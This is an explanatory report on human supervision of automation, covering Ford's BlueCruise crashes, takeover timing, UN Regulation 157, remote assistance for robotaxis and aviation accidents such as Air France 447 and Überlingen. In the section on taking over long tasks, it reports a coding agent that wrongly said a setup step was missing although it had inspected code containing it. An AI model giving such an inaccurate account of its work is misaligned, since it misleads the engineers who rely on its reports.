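- Ford should change the monitoring in new vehicles so that it adds up short glances away, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone, and warns drivers sooner.
- Ford should also require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and set tighter limits on speeding.
- The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, should require monitoring of this standard in all new cars with similar systems.
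- NHTSA should require these cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash.
- It should also require them to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for the design of such systems, including their maximum speeds.

It also repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving.

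Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, as Skores (2026) reported in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The statement is consistent with the findings but doesn't address them, because the count that restarted after 0.2 seconds and the cruise control that ignored stationary cars both worked as Ford had designed them.

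Ford also had early evidence of the problem. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, when BlueCruise was still in development, showing that some drivers in Ford's research stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings. Ford says it improved the dashboard graphics and warning messages before the launch. It also says BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but its research suggests that some may not.

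Ford also cites more than half a billion miles of safe travel. According to the Journal, it has reported 32 crashes to regulators in which its automation may have been on, three of them fatal. These figures would give a low crash rate, but an unreliable one, because BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on motorways with no junctions or pedestrians, and Ford doesn't hear about every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

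### Comparing the remedies

Monitoring the driver's eyes is better than checking for hands on the wheel, because a hands-on-wheel check is easy to fool. Before a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver used the automation for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. But how well a gaze monitor works depends on how it defines attention. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, defines it more strictly than Ford does. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and the driver must look at the road for two seconds to restart the count.

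Under the three-second rule, the San Antonio driver would have received his last warning 10 to 13 seconds before the crash instead of 8. The ten-second rule might have produced another, but the car recorded too little of his earlier behaviour to show when. Stricter rules also produce more warnings for drivers looking away for good reasons, such as checking a mirror or reading a road sign. A camera also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at a stopped car intends to respond to it. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw the hazard but expected the car to deal with it.

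Escalating warnings are meant for drivers who ignore the first one. BlueCruise shows a message, then adds a chime, then a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes. Neither driver got beyond the chime. In San Antonio the warnings probably did make the driver look up, but the sequence restarted each time. Such warnings can also become routine. In another study that the NTSB cites, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average. A driver may come to treat the warning as a reminder to touch the wheel, then let go again. One answer is to count warnings over the whole journey and end hands-free driving after, say, the third. The limit would have to allow for a false alarm or two.

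Another approach is to give the task back to the person from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while they did two other tasks by hand. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some participants then ran the engine task themselves for ten minutes. When the task was automated again, they noticed significantly more failures than before.

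This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, at least briefly and in a laboratory. But drivers who paid for hands-free driving may dislike having to steer every half-hour, and each change of control has its own risks. If they can choose when to take over, they will probably choose the easiest stretch of road. A milder version lets the driver steer together with the car. According to research cited by the NTSB, the car then keeps to its lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged. This works only if they hold the wheel. BlueCruise allowed small steering corrections, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver was apparently resting her forearms on it.

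Planted faults address the pharmacist's problem directly. Airport security services do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. If the pharmacy slipped two wrong packs into each day's 400, the pharmacist would see wrong packs 50 times as often as before, and skipping checks would no longer seem harmless. Her manager could also measure how well she checks. If she missed 12 of the 40 planted packs in a month, about 30% of the real errors might be getting through too.

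That estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble real ones. If every planted pack has the wrong colour of pill, the pharmacist will learn to check the colour and may still miss a wrong dose. Staff can also warn one another when a test is under way. The pharmacy needs a reliable way to catch any planted pack the pharmacist misses before it reaches a patient. There is no such safeguard on a motorway, so nobody can plant a stationary car in front of a driver. Showing a fake one on the dashboard would reward the driver for watching the dashboard instead of the road.

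Limits on where a system may run don't depend on the driver's cooperation. Ford restricts hands-free driving to roads it has mapped and approved, which the NTSB praised, but both crashes happened on approved roads. The restriction kept BlueCruise away from junctions but allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, even though above 65 mph the cruise control didn't respond to stationary cars. Limits should be based on what the system can't do, which here would mean lowering the top speed at night or making the car able to stop for obstacles ahead.

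From September 2029, US rules will require most new cars to be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight or at night, and to at least begin braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. No form of driver monitoring has been shown to have a benefit that large, so designers should make the machine handle the rare case itself, where they can, before trying to keep a person watching for it.

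### When skill fades

An operator who is watching closely may still be too out of practice to help, as Bainbridge argued. The most discussed recent evidence comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres then did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date.

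The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

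A fall of that size would matter to patients if AI caused it, but the study can't show that it did. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced. AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, so this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too.

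Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time for doctors with this much experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. If so, they might need only a reminder and a few examinations without AI, rather than the retraining that a lost skill would require. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then testing all of them without it, first immediately and again after a week of unassisted work.

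In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied which flying skills fade by testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots who reported keeping their minds on the flight while the automation was flying tended to do better at these tasks.

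With 16 pilots, the study was too small to show how fast each skill fades. All of the pilots had also learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, and people who start their careers with automation may have less skill to retain.

Aviation rules on practice deal mainly with handling the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. Since 2019, airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings. In 2013 the agency encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand during ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but it set no minimum number of hours. Drivers don't have to practise to keep their licences, no matter how long they have relied on automated steering.

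Casner and colleagues' results suggest that an airline could get more from its practice time by having pilots practice the thinking involved in flying as well as handling the aircraft. For example, one pilot could leave the autopilot on, turn off their map display for ten minutes in quiet airspace, and work out where the aircraft is and when to start descending. The other pilot can keep a map on to check the answers.

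## Handing control to a person at short notice

A takeover request is a system's signal that a person must resume control within a set time. A pilot who practises without the map display knows when the exercise will start, but in a real takeover the system determines when the request comes, and the person may be reading, talking or half asleep. The set time has to cover everything the person needs to do, and moving their hands to the controls is only a small part of that.

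### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) while its driver reads a message on a phone, as an eyes-off system allows. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings, and the car can't steer without them. The takeover has seven stages:

1. The car detects that it is approaching its limit.
2. It signals to the driver.
3. The driver looks up.
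4. The driver grasps the situation.
5. The driver decides what to do.
6. The driver acts, by braking or steering.
7. The driver gets the car back to a steady speed and position.

The driver's hands often reach the wheel before the fourth stage is complete. An alarm alone can trigger a practised movement, but the driver needs information from several places to understand the situation, and some of it takes time to appear. For example, the driver has to watch a car in the mirror for a moment, or look twice, to judge whether it is catching up.

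Takeover times can hide this gap, because researchers usually measure only up to the driver's first input. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that a number of studies count a takeover as soon as the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10%. A startled driver who jerks the wheel towards an occupied lane would therefore record a short takeover time.

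### How much warning is enough

The warning has to last longer than all the driver's stages added together, and it has to do so for a slow driver, not only an average one. These invented figures show the difference:

| Stage | Typical driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the signal and looks up | 1 s | 3 s |
| Grasps the situation | 2 s | 5 s |
| Decides | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Takes the wheel and acts | 1 s | 2 s |
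| Steadies the car | 2.5 s | 4 s |
| **Total** | **7 s** | **16 s** |

A ten-second warning at 30 metres a second gives the driver 300 metres before the roadworks. A typical driver needs 210 metres to take over, but a slow driver needs 480 and would not have the car under control until 180 metres into the roadworks. The 480-metre figure is cautious because it adds up slow times for every stage, and few people are slow at all of them. A designer would do better to time whole takeovers and plan for, say, the slowest one in a thousand.

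Now suppose the car detects that its lane is blocked only two seconds before it gets there. It is 60 metres from the blockage, and braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs about 56 metres to stop. The driver would have to brake almost as soon as the alarm sounded. The average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected was 2.72 seconds, in which the car would travel 82 metres. Even with a louder alarm, the car would have to brake by itself or travel slowly enough to detect the blockage in time.

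### What the takeover experiments found

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average times for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what caused the differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
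| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Receiving a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly even when they don't have to.

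A short takeover time isn't necessarily good, as the first row shows. People with more time use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. In one study, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Short times tend to come from emergencies, and some experiments found that drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load reacted quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review of eleven studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that longer warnings produce slower but better takeovers, and that less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds is adequate. Researchers have also linked fatigue and alcohol to poorer control after a takeover, which a measure of the first reaction could miss.

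The averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people are about a second faster on their second takeover. A car owner might go months between takeover requests, so nearly every takeover could be like a first one. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and only five of the studies used a real car.

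Crashes come from the slowest responses. Suppose individual takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times. About one driver in 100 would take more than 8 seconds to make a first input, and about one in 370 would take more than 10. These figures are only an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their results can't show how much warning would be safe.

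### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not take over when asked. It covers cars that keep their lane automatically at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties, but each country has to write the rules into its own law before drivers can use such a system.

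A "transition demand" is the regulation's name for a takeover request. It follows a fixed sequence:

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and switch off any film or game on its own screens |
| Within 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger and add a physical cue, such as vibration |
| After at least 10 seconds without a response | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it puts on its hazard lights and brakes gently to a stop |

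The car must keep driving throughout the takeover demand. It may slow down, but may stop only if the situation requires it. It may treat a hand on the wheel as a takeover only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a sensible safeguard against a sleepy driver grabbing the wheel, but a driver can look at the road for a second or two before understanding what is on it.

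When a limit is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before the limit if the driver does not respond. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres in ten seconds and needs another 113 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the demand must begin at least 413 metres before the limit. The slow driver in the invented example, who acts after 12 seconds, would take over after the car had begun to brake.

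But the driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds. When something unexpected happens, the car only has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and after a severe failure it may begin the stop immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, and it may delay giving up control until the danger has passed. It must also be able to stop for a stationary vehicle from any operating speed. Ford's BlueCruise, which relied on the driver to watch the road, didn't meet that standard in San Antonio.

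The manoeuvre is meant to end in a minimal risk condition, the safe state for an automated vehicle that can't continue. Cars that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a better stopping place, but if the hard shoulder is out of reach, the car may stop where it is, which would leave it in the same position as the Honda that the Ford hit.

### Eyes-off driving on sale

The two best-known systems have largely disappeared from new cars. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for speeds of up to 60 km/h and later 95 km/h, but left it out of the refreshed S-Class and EQS (Auto.cz, *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*). BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 until mid-2026, only on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h (Auto.cz, *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*).

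Both companies cited weak demand and high costs, so their retreat isn't evidence that the takeovers failed. But the restrictions that made takeovers manageable also made the product less useful. At 60 km/h, a car travels only 167 metres during a ten-second warning and another 35 in a gentle stop, but drivers who mostly wanted help at 120 km/h got little for their money. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) also cites liability, because the manufacturer is responsible while an eyes-off system is driving.

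China approved its first two eyes-off models for sale in December 2025. One may operate eyes-off at up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. BYD has a permit to test at 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). In the United States, General Motors promises eyes-off motorway driving by 2028, and AP's *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* quotes an analyst who expects several other companies to aim for the same year. Mercedes plans a successor to its eyes-off system, for use at up to 130 km/h, but hasn't given a date.

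### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. One co-pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls.

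He had taken over an aircraft that now handled differently. When the flight computers lost reliable airspeed, they switched to a different set of control rules, in which the aircraft rolled more readily and no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The crew then had to work out the rest from what the cockpit showed them:

| What the crew needed to know | What the cockpit showed |
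|---|---|
| The airspeed readings were wrong | A sudden drop in speed, and messages about other functions, but none stating that the readings disagreed |
| The aircraft had been flying normally and needed only steady pitch and thrust | An alarm and several messages about what had stopped working |
| The aircraft was stalling | A stall alarm, but also flight directors that sometimes called for the nose to go up |

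The other co-pilot remarked after about 11 seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, so the crew recognized part of the problem quickly. But the pilot flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. A continuous stall alarm began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

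The captain returned after about a minute and a half. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and he had seen none of what led to it. The stall alarm then became misleading. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the alarm, so it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

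The BEA found that the pilot's inputs destabilized the aircraft, and that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it or recognized the stall. Other crews of similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the missing message can't explain the whole accident. But these co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and they had to work out what had failed just as they took over the controls. The computers had already detected that the readings disagreed, which is why the autopilot disconnected. The BEA asked European regulators to study whether crews should get a dedicated warning in such cases.

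### How complexity lengthens the stages

Automation delays the first stage when it compensates for a growing fault, as the autopilot does when it corrects for ice on one wing. Suppose a car's steering software is correcting for a slowly leaking tyre. It can correct by up to 3 degrees and must add a tenth of a degree each minute, so it reaches its limit after half an hour. A message at 1.5 degrees would give the driver 15 minutes' notice. Similarly, while the pilot of flight 447 held the nose up, automatic trim moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail from 3 to 13 degrees in about a minute. This helped to keep the nose up, and nobody in the cockpit appears to have noticed.

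People take longer to grasp a situation when several alarms go off at once. One blocked sensor can disable a dozen functions that depend on it, and each may produce its own message. At three seconds a message, a crew needs 36 seconds to read them all, and still has to work out the common cause. On flight 447, that would have left ten seconds before the stall alarm began.

A person who takes over a long task also has more history to reconstruct. A driver mostly needs to know where the other cars are now, but someone who takes over from a software agent (an AI system that carries out a multi-step computer task by itself) has to find out which of its earlier steps were sound. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place after its own search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup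 step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. An engineer who read only the latest report might add the step a second time.

Yan and colleagues also examined whether earlier errors help predict later ones. They fitted models to records of coding sessions and tested them on 78 other sessions containing 52 errors. The models predicted errors better when they used the history of earlier ones. The analysis is exploratory and some of its labels are provisional, but it suggests that a person called in after one error should expect to find more. Further errors can accumulate while the first goes undetected.

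### Choosing how to hand over

When a system can predict that it will reach its limit, the simplest improvement is to warn the driver earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or messages from vehicles further ahead, rather than new kinds of alarm. But predictions made from further away are more often wrong, and if half of all early warnings are unnecessary, drivers may start waiting for a second warning before responding. The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down. If it brakes gently from 30 to 20 metres a second as soon as it detects the roadworks, it takes nearly 14 seconds to cover the 300 metres instead of 10.

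Handing over in steps lets the machine keep doing what it still can while the person catches up. An autopilot without airspeed could in principle hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady, which would have given the crew of flight 447 time to read their messages. The danger is that the person leaves a task to the machine after the machine has handed it over. United Nations rules allow a car to withdraw its steering support gradually after a takeover, but forbid it to switch automatically to a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed. That seems right for cars, because a driver who has just looked up from a phone would struggle to work out which tasks are now theirs.

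A summary can shorten the search for an explanation if it covers what has changed, what still works and what to do first. For flight 447 it might have read "Airspeeds disagree. Keep pitch and thrust steady." But if the system's diagnosis is wrong, its summary will be wrong too. The coding agent's summary would have repeated its mistake about the missing setup. In 2022, the National Academies committee still saw a need for research on how people could quickly rebuild their awareness after working with highly automated systems.

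The remaining option is never to require a takeover. The machine brings itself to a safe state, and a person may then help, for example remotely, without a deadline. Safety no longer depends on how quickly a driver responds, but the machine needs backup steering, brakes and power, and somewhere safe to stop. An eyes-off car already needs much of this equipment in case its driver doesn't respond. Its manufacturer therefore pays for a car that can briefly manage without the driver, but the buyer still has to stay ready to drive. Mercedes expects its next big step to be cars that need no supervision within set limits, though not until after 2030.

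An aircraft in cruise can't stop, and most cars will have several kinds of limit, so designers will usually need a mixture of responses. They can sort the limits by how far ahead the machine detects them. The car's map shows the end of an approved road minutes in advance, so the car can ask the driver to take over and stop if the driver doesn't respond. Roadworks detected 15 seconds ahead leave most drivers enough time to take over, provided the car slows down at once and keeps steering until they are ready. If the car detects a stopped lorry two seconds ahead, it has to deal with the lorry itself and involve the driver afterwards.

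## Answering the system's questions and settling disagreements

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over, so when its software can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote operator. The operator has a few seconds to understand a street they weren't watching. Their answer may be wrong, or the car may have better evidence than they do, so the company has to decide in advance whether the operator's answer or the software's assessment takes priority when they conflict.

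### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice or information that a distant person gives to a vehicle that does its own driving. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The vehicle meets something its software can't classify or get past, and stops or slows down.
2. It sends camera images with a question, or with a plan for the person to approve.
3. The company's software assigns the request to an assistant who is free.
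4. The assistant answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The vehicle compares the answer with what its sensors detect, and either acts on it or rejects it.

Seven American companies explained to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 how people help their self-driving vehicles. Aurora's driverless lorries ask for help with problems such as unusual road closures. If nobody answers, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Motional's cars propose a plan, and a human assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area.

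Waymo's assistants do anything from checking whether a car is empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They don't watch particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, so an assistant has probably never seen a car before its question arrives. Usually the car resolves the question before anyone replies, but it can't do this for every job. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, the NTSB reported.

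The questions change as the software improves. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% did by 2026, according to the company's letter to Markey. As Bainbridge warned, people are left with the problems engineers haven't yet solved. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles request help.

### Advice or control

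Waymo told Markey that its assistants never drive its cars. It has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. The tool lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla's remote assistants can drive the car themselves as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

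A self-driving car that only takes advice from a remote operator remains responsible for avoiding collisions, so a slow or broken connection should leave it stuck rather than make it dangerous. But it stays stuck if its software can't find an acceptable way to follow the advice. A remote driver can free it, but has to steer using pictures that are out of date.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected the one-way delays in sending information between vehicle and assistant. A dash means the report gives no figure.

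| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, assistants in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote advice, but it would probably be much longer. Waymo's average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, the round trip to the Philippines takes half a second, and the assistant's reading and thinking take most of the rest. An extra fifth of a second makes little difference when the car is waiting at the kerb.

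The delay matters more when the person is driving. If a child steps out in front of a car going 10 mph, a half-second delay adds about 2.2 metres to the stopping distance, on top of the distance the car covers while the remote driver reacts. Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its assistants drive at that speed, and it gave Markey no figure for its delay.

### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both its stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

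According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo and passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

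The self-driving car had done better than four other drivers until a person intervened. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and hasn't determined the probable cause. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028.

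Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether they had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The licence question arises because about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. A slow connection also looks like an unlikely explanation. The bus's stop arms were out when the Waymo stopped and still out when it left, so a picture a second or two old should have shown them.

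### What the question left out

The prompt asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could therefore have meant any of these:

- The vehicle isn't a school bus.
- It is a school bus, but its signals are off.
- The assistant can't see any signals.

The third meaning is a reason to stay put. An assistant might fail to see the signals because of glare, a poor camera angle, or a still picture taken between flashes. The NTSB hasn't reported what the assistant could see or whether they could answer "can't tell".

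The question also didn't say what the car would do once it had an answer. It sounds like a routine request to label a picture, but the answer let a stopped car drive past a bus that was loading children. An assistant who knew the answer would release the car might have looked again. The question, as the NTSB quotes it, also didn't mention what the car had already detected. By the time the assistant answered, four cars had driven past the bus, which may have made it look as if there was no reason to stop.

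A better prompt might read "Stopped for a possible school bus, stop arms out. Stay or pass?", with "can't tell" as a third answer that keeps the car where it is. This prompt would take longer to read, and Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness. The company also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, which encourages care but might discourage assistants from reporting that a question confused them.

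### When a second check adds nothing

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Markey's office questioned this because the car in Austin had followed wrong advice.

Both can be true if the car checks only for some kinds of danger. In Waymo's example of a rejected suggestion, a car delays taking a proposed path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The car can detect the cyclist regardless of the assistant's suggestion. In Austin, the road past the bus may well have been clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. Passing was unsafe because of what the bus's signals meant, which was what the car had asked about. If the software replaced its own reading of the signals with the assistant's, it had no other way to check the answer.

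Suppose cars meet 10,000 school buses with their signals on. The software fails to recognize the signals in 100 cases, and an assistant who looks at the pictures wrongly answers "No" once in 50. The number of buses that the cars pass depends on how the company combines the two:

| Rule | Buses passed illegally |
|---|---|
| The car relies on its own reading | 100 |
| The car always asks, and follows the answer | 200 |
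| The car passes only if it and the assistant both find the signals off | 2 |

Under the second rule, the software's reading doesn't affect the result, so the company pays for two checks but uses only one, whereas the third rule uses both. However, the figure of 2 assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, and low sun that blinds the cameras would probably mislead both.

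Waymo's school-bus problem also had a cause that didn't involve an assistant. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its signals were still on. The software was designed to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. After an update in August 2025 changed how it predicted what others would do, it sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and should move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November, eight weeks before the assistant in Michigan answered "No".

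To someone on the street, the two failures look identical. A company that counted only illegal passes could fix one cause, then see an incident with the other cause and wrongly conclude that the fix hadn't worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The agency is investigating whether the update failed, since most of the violations came after it. To answer that, investigators will need to know which of the later violations involved an assistant.

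### Überlingen

In Austin the car asked for advice and had time to wait. Deciding who has final authority is harder when a person and a machine give opposite orders and someone must obey one immediately.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the 2004 report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, a controller in Zurich who was working alone at two screens noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, and the cargo plane's instructed its crew to descend.

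These systems exchange signals so that one aircraft is directed to climb and the other to descend. The cargo crew obeyed their system's order to descend. The Tupolev's system ordered a climb, but its crew were already descending on the controller's instruction. The controller didn't know about the automatic orders and repeated his instruction, so the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided 43 seconds after his first instruction, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

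Either plan would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed the machines, one climbing and the other descending at the usual 1,500 feet a minute, the planes would have separated vertically by 50 feet a second, or 1,000 feet in 20 seconds. If both had followed the controller, the cargo plane would have stayed level while the Tupolev went below it. Instead, the cargo crew followed the machine and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. The BFU found that the rules on which order to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev crew's manuals gave them grounds to put the controller first.

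In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, changed its procedures so that a pilot must follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller orders the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports an order from the system, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers later improved the system's ability to reverse its orders when one of the two aircraft isn't complying.

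The rule favours the machine because the two systems coordinate a joint plan before issuing any instructions and update it every second. A controller who notices the conflict late has older information and can speak to only one crew at a time. Machines in general don't have these advantages.

### The 737 MAX

Software also had a kind of priority on the Boeing 737 MAX, with far less justification. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

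On 29 October 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up. MCAS could act again five seconds after he released the switch, and he countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer corrected by less each time, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

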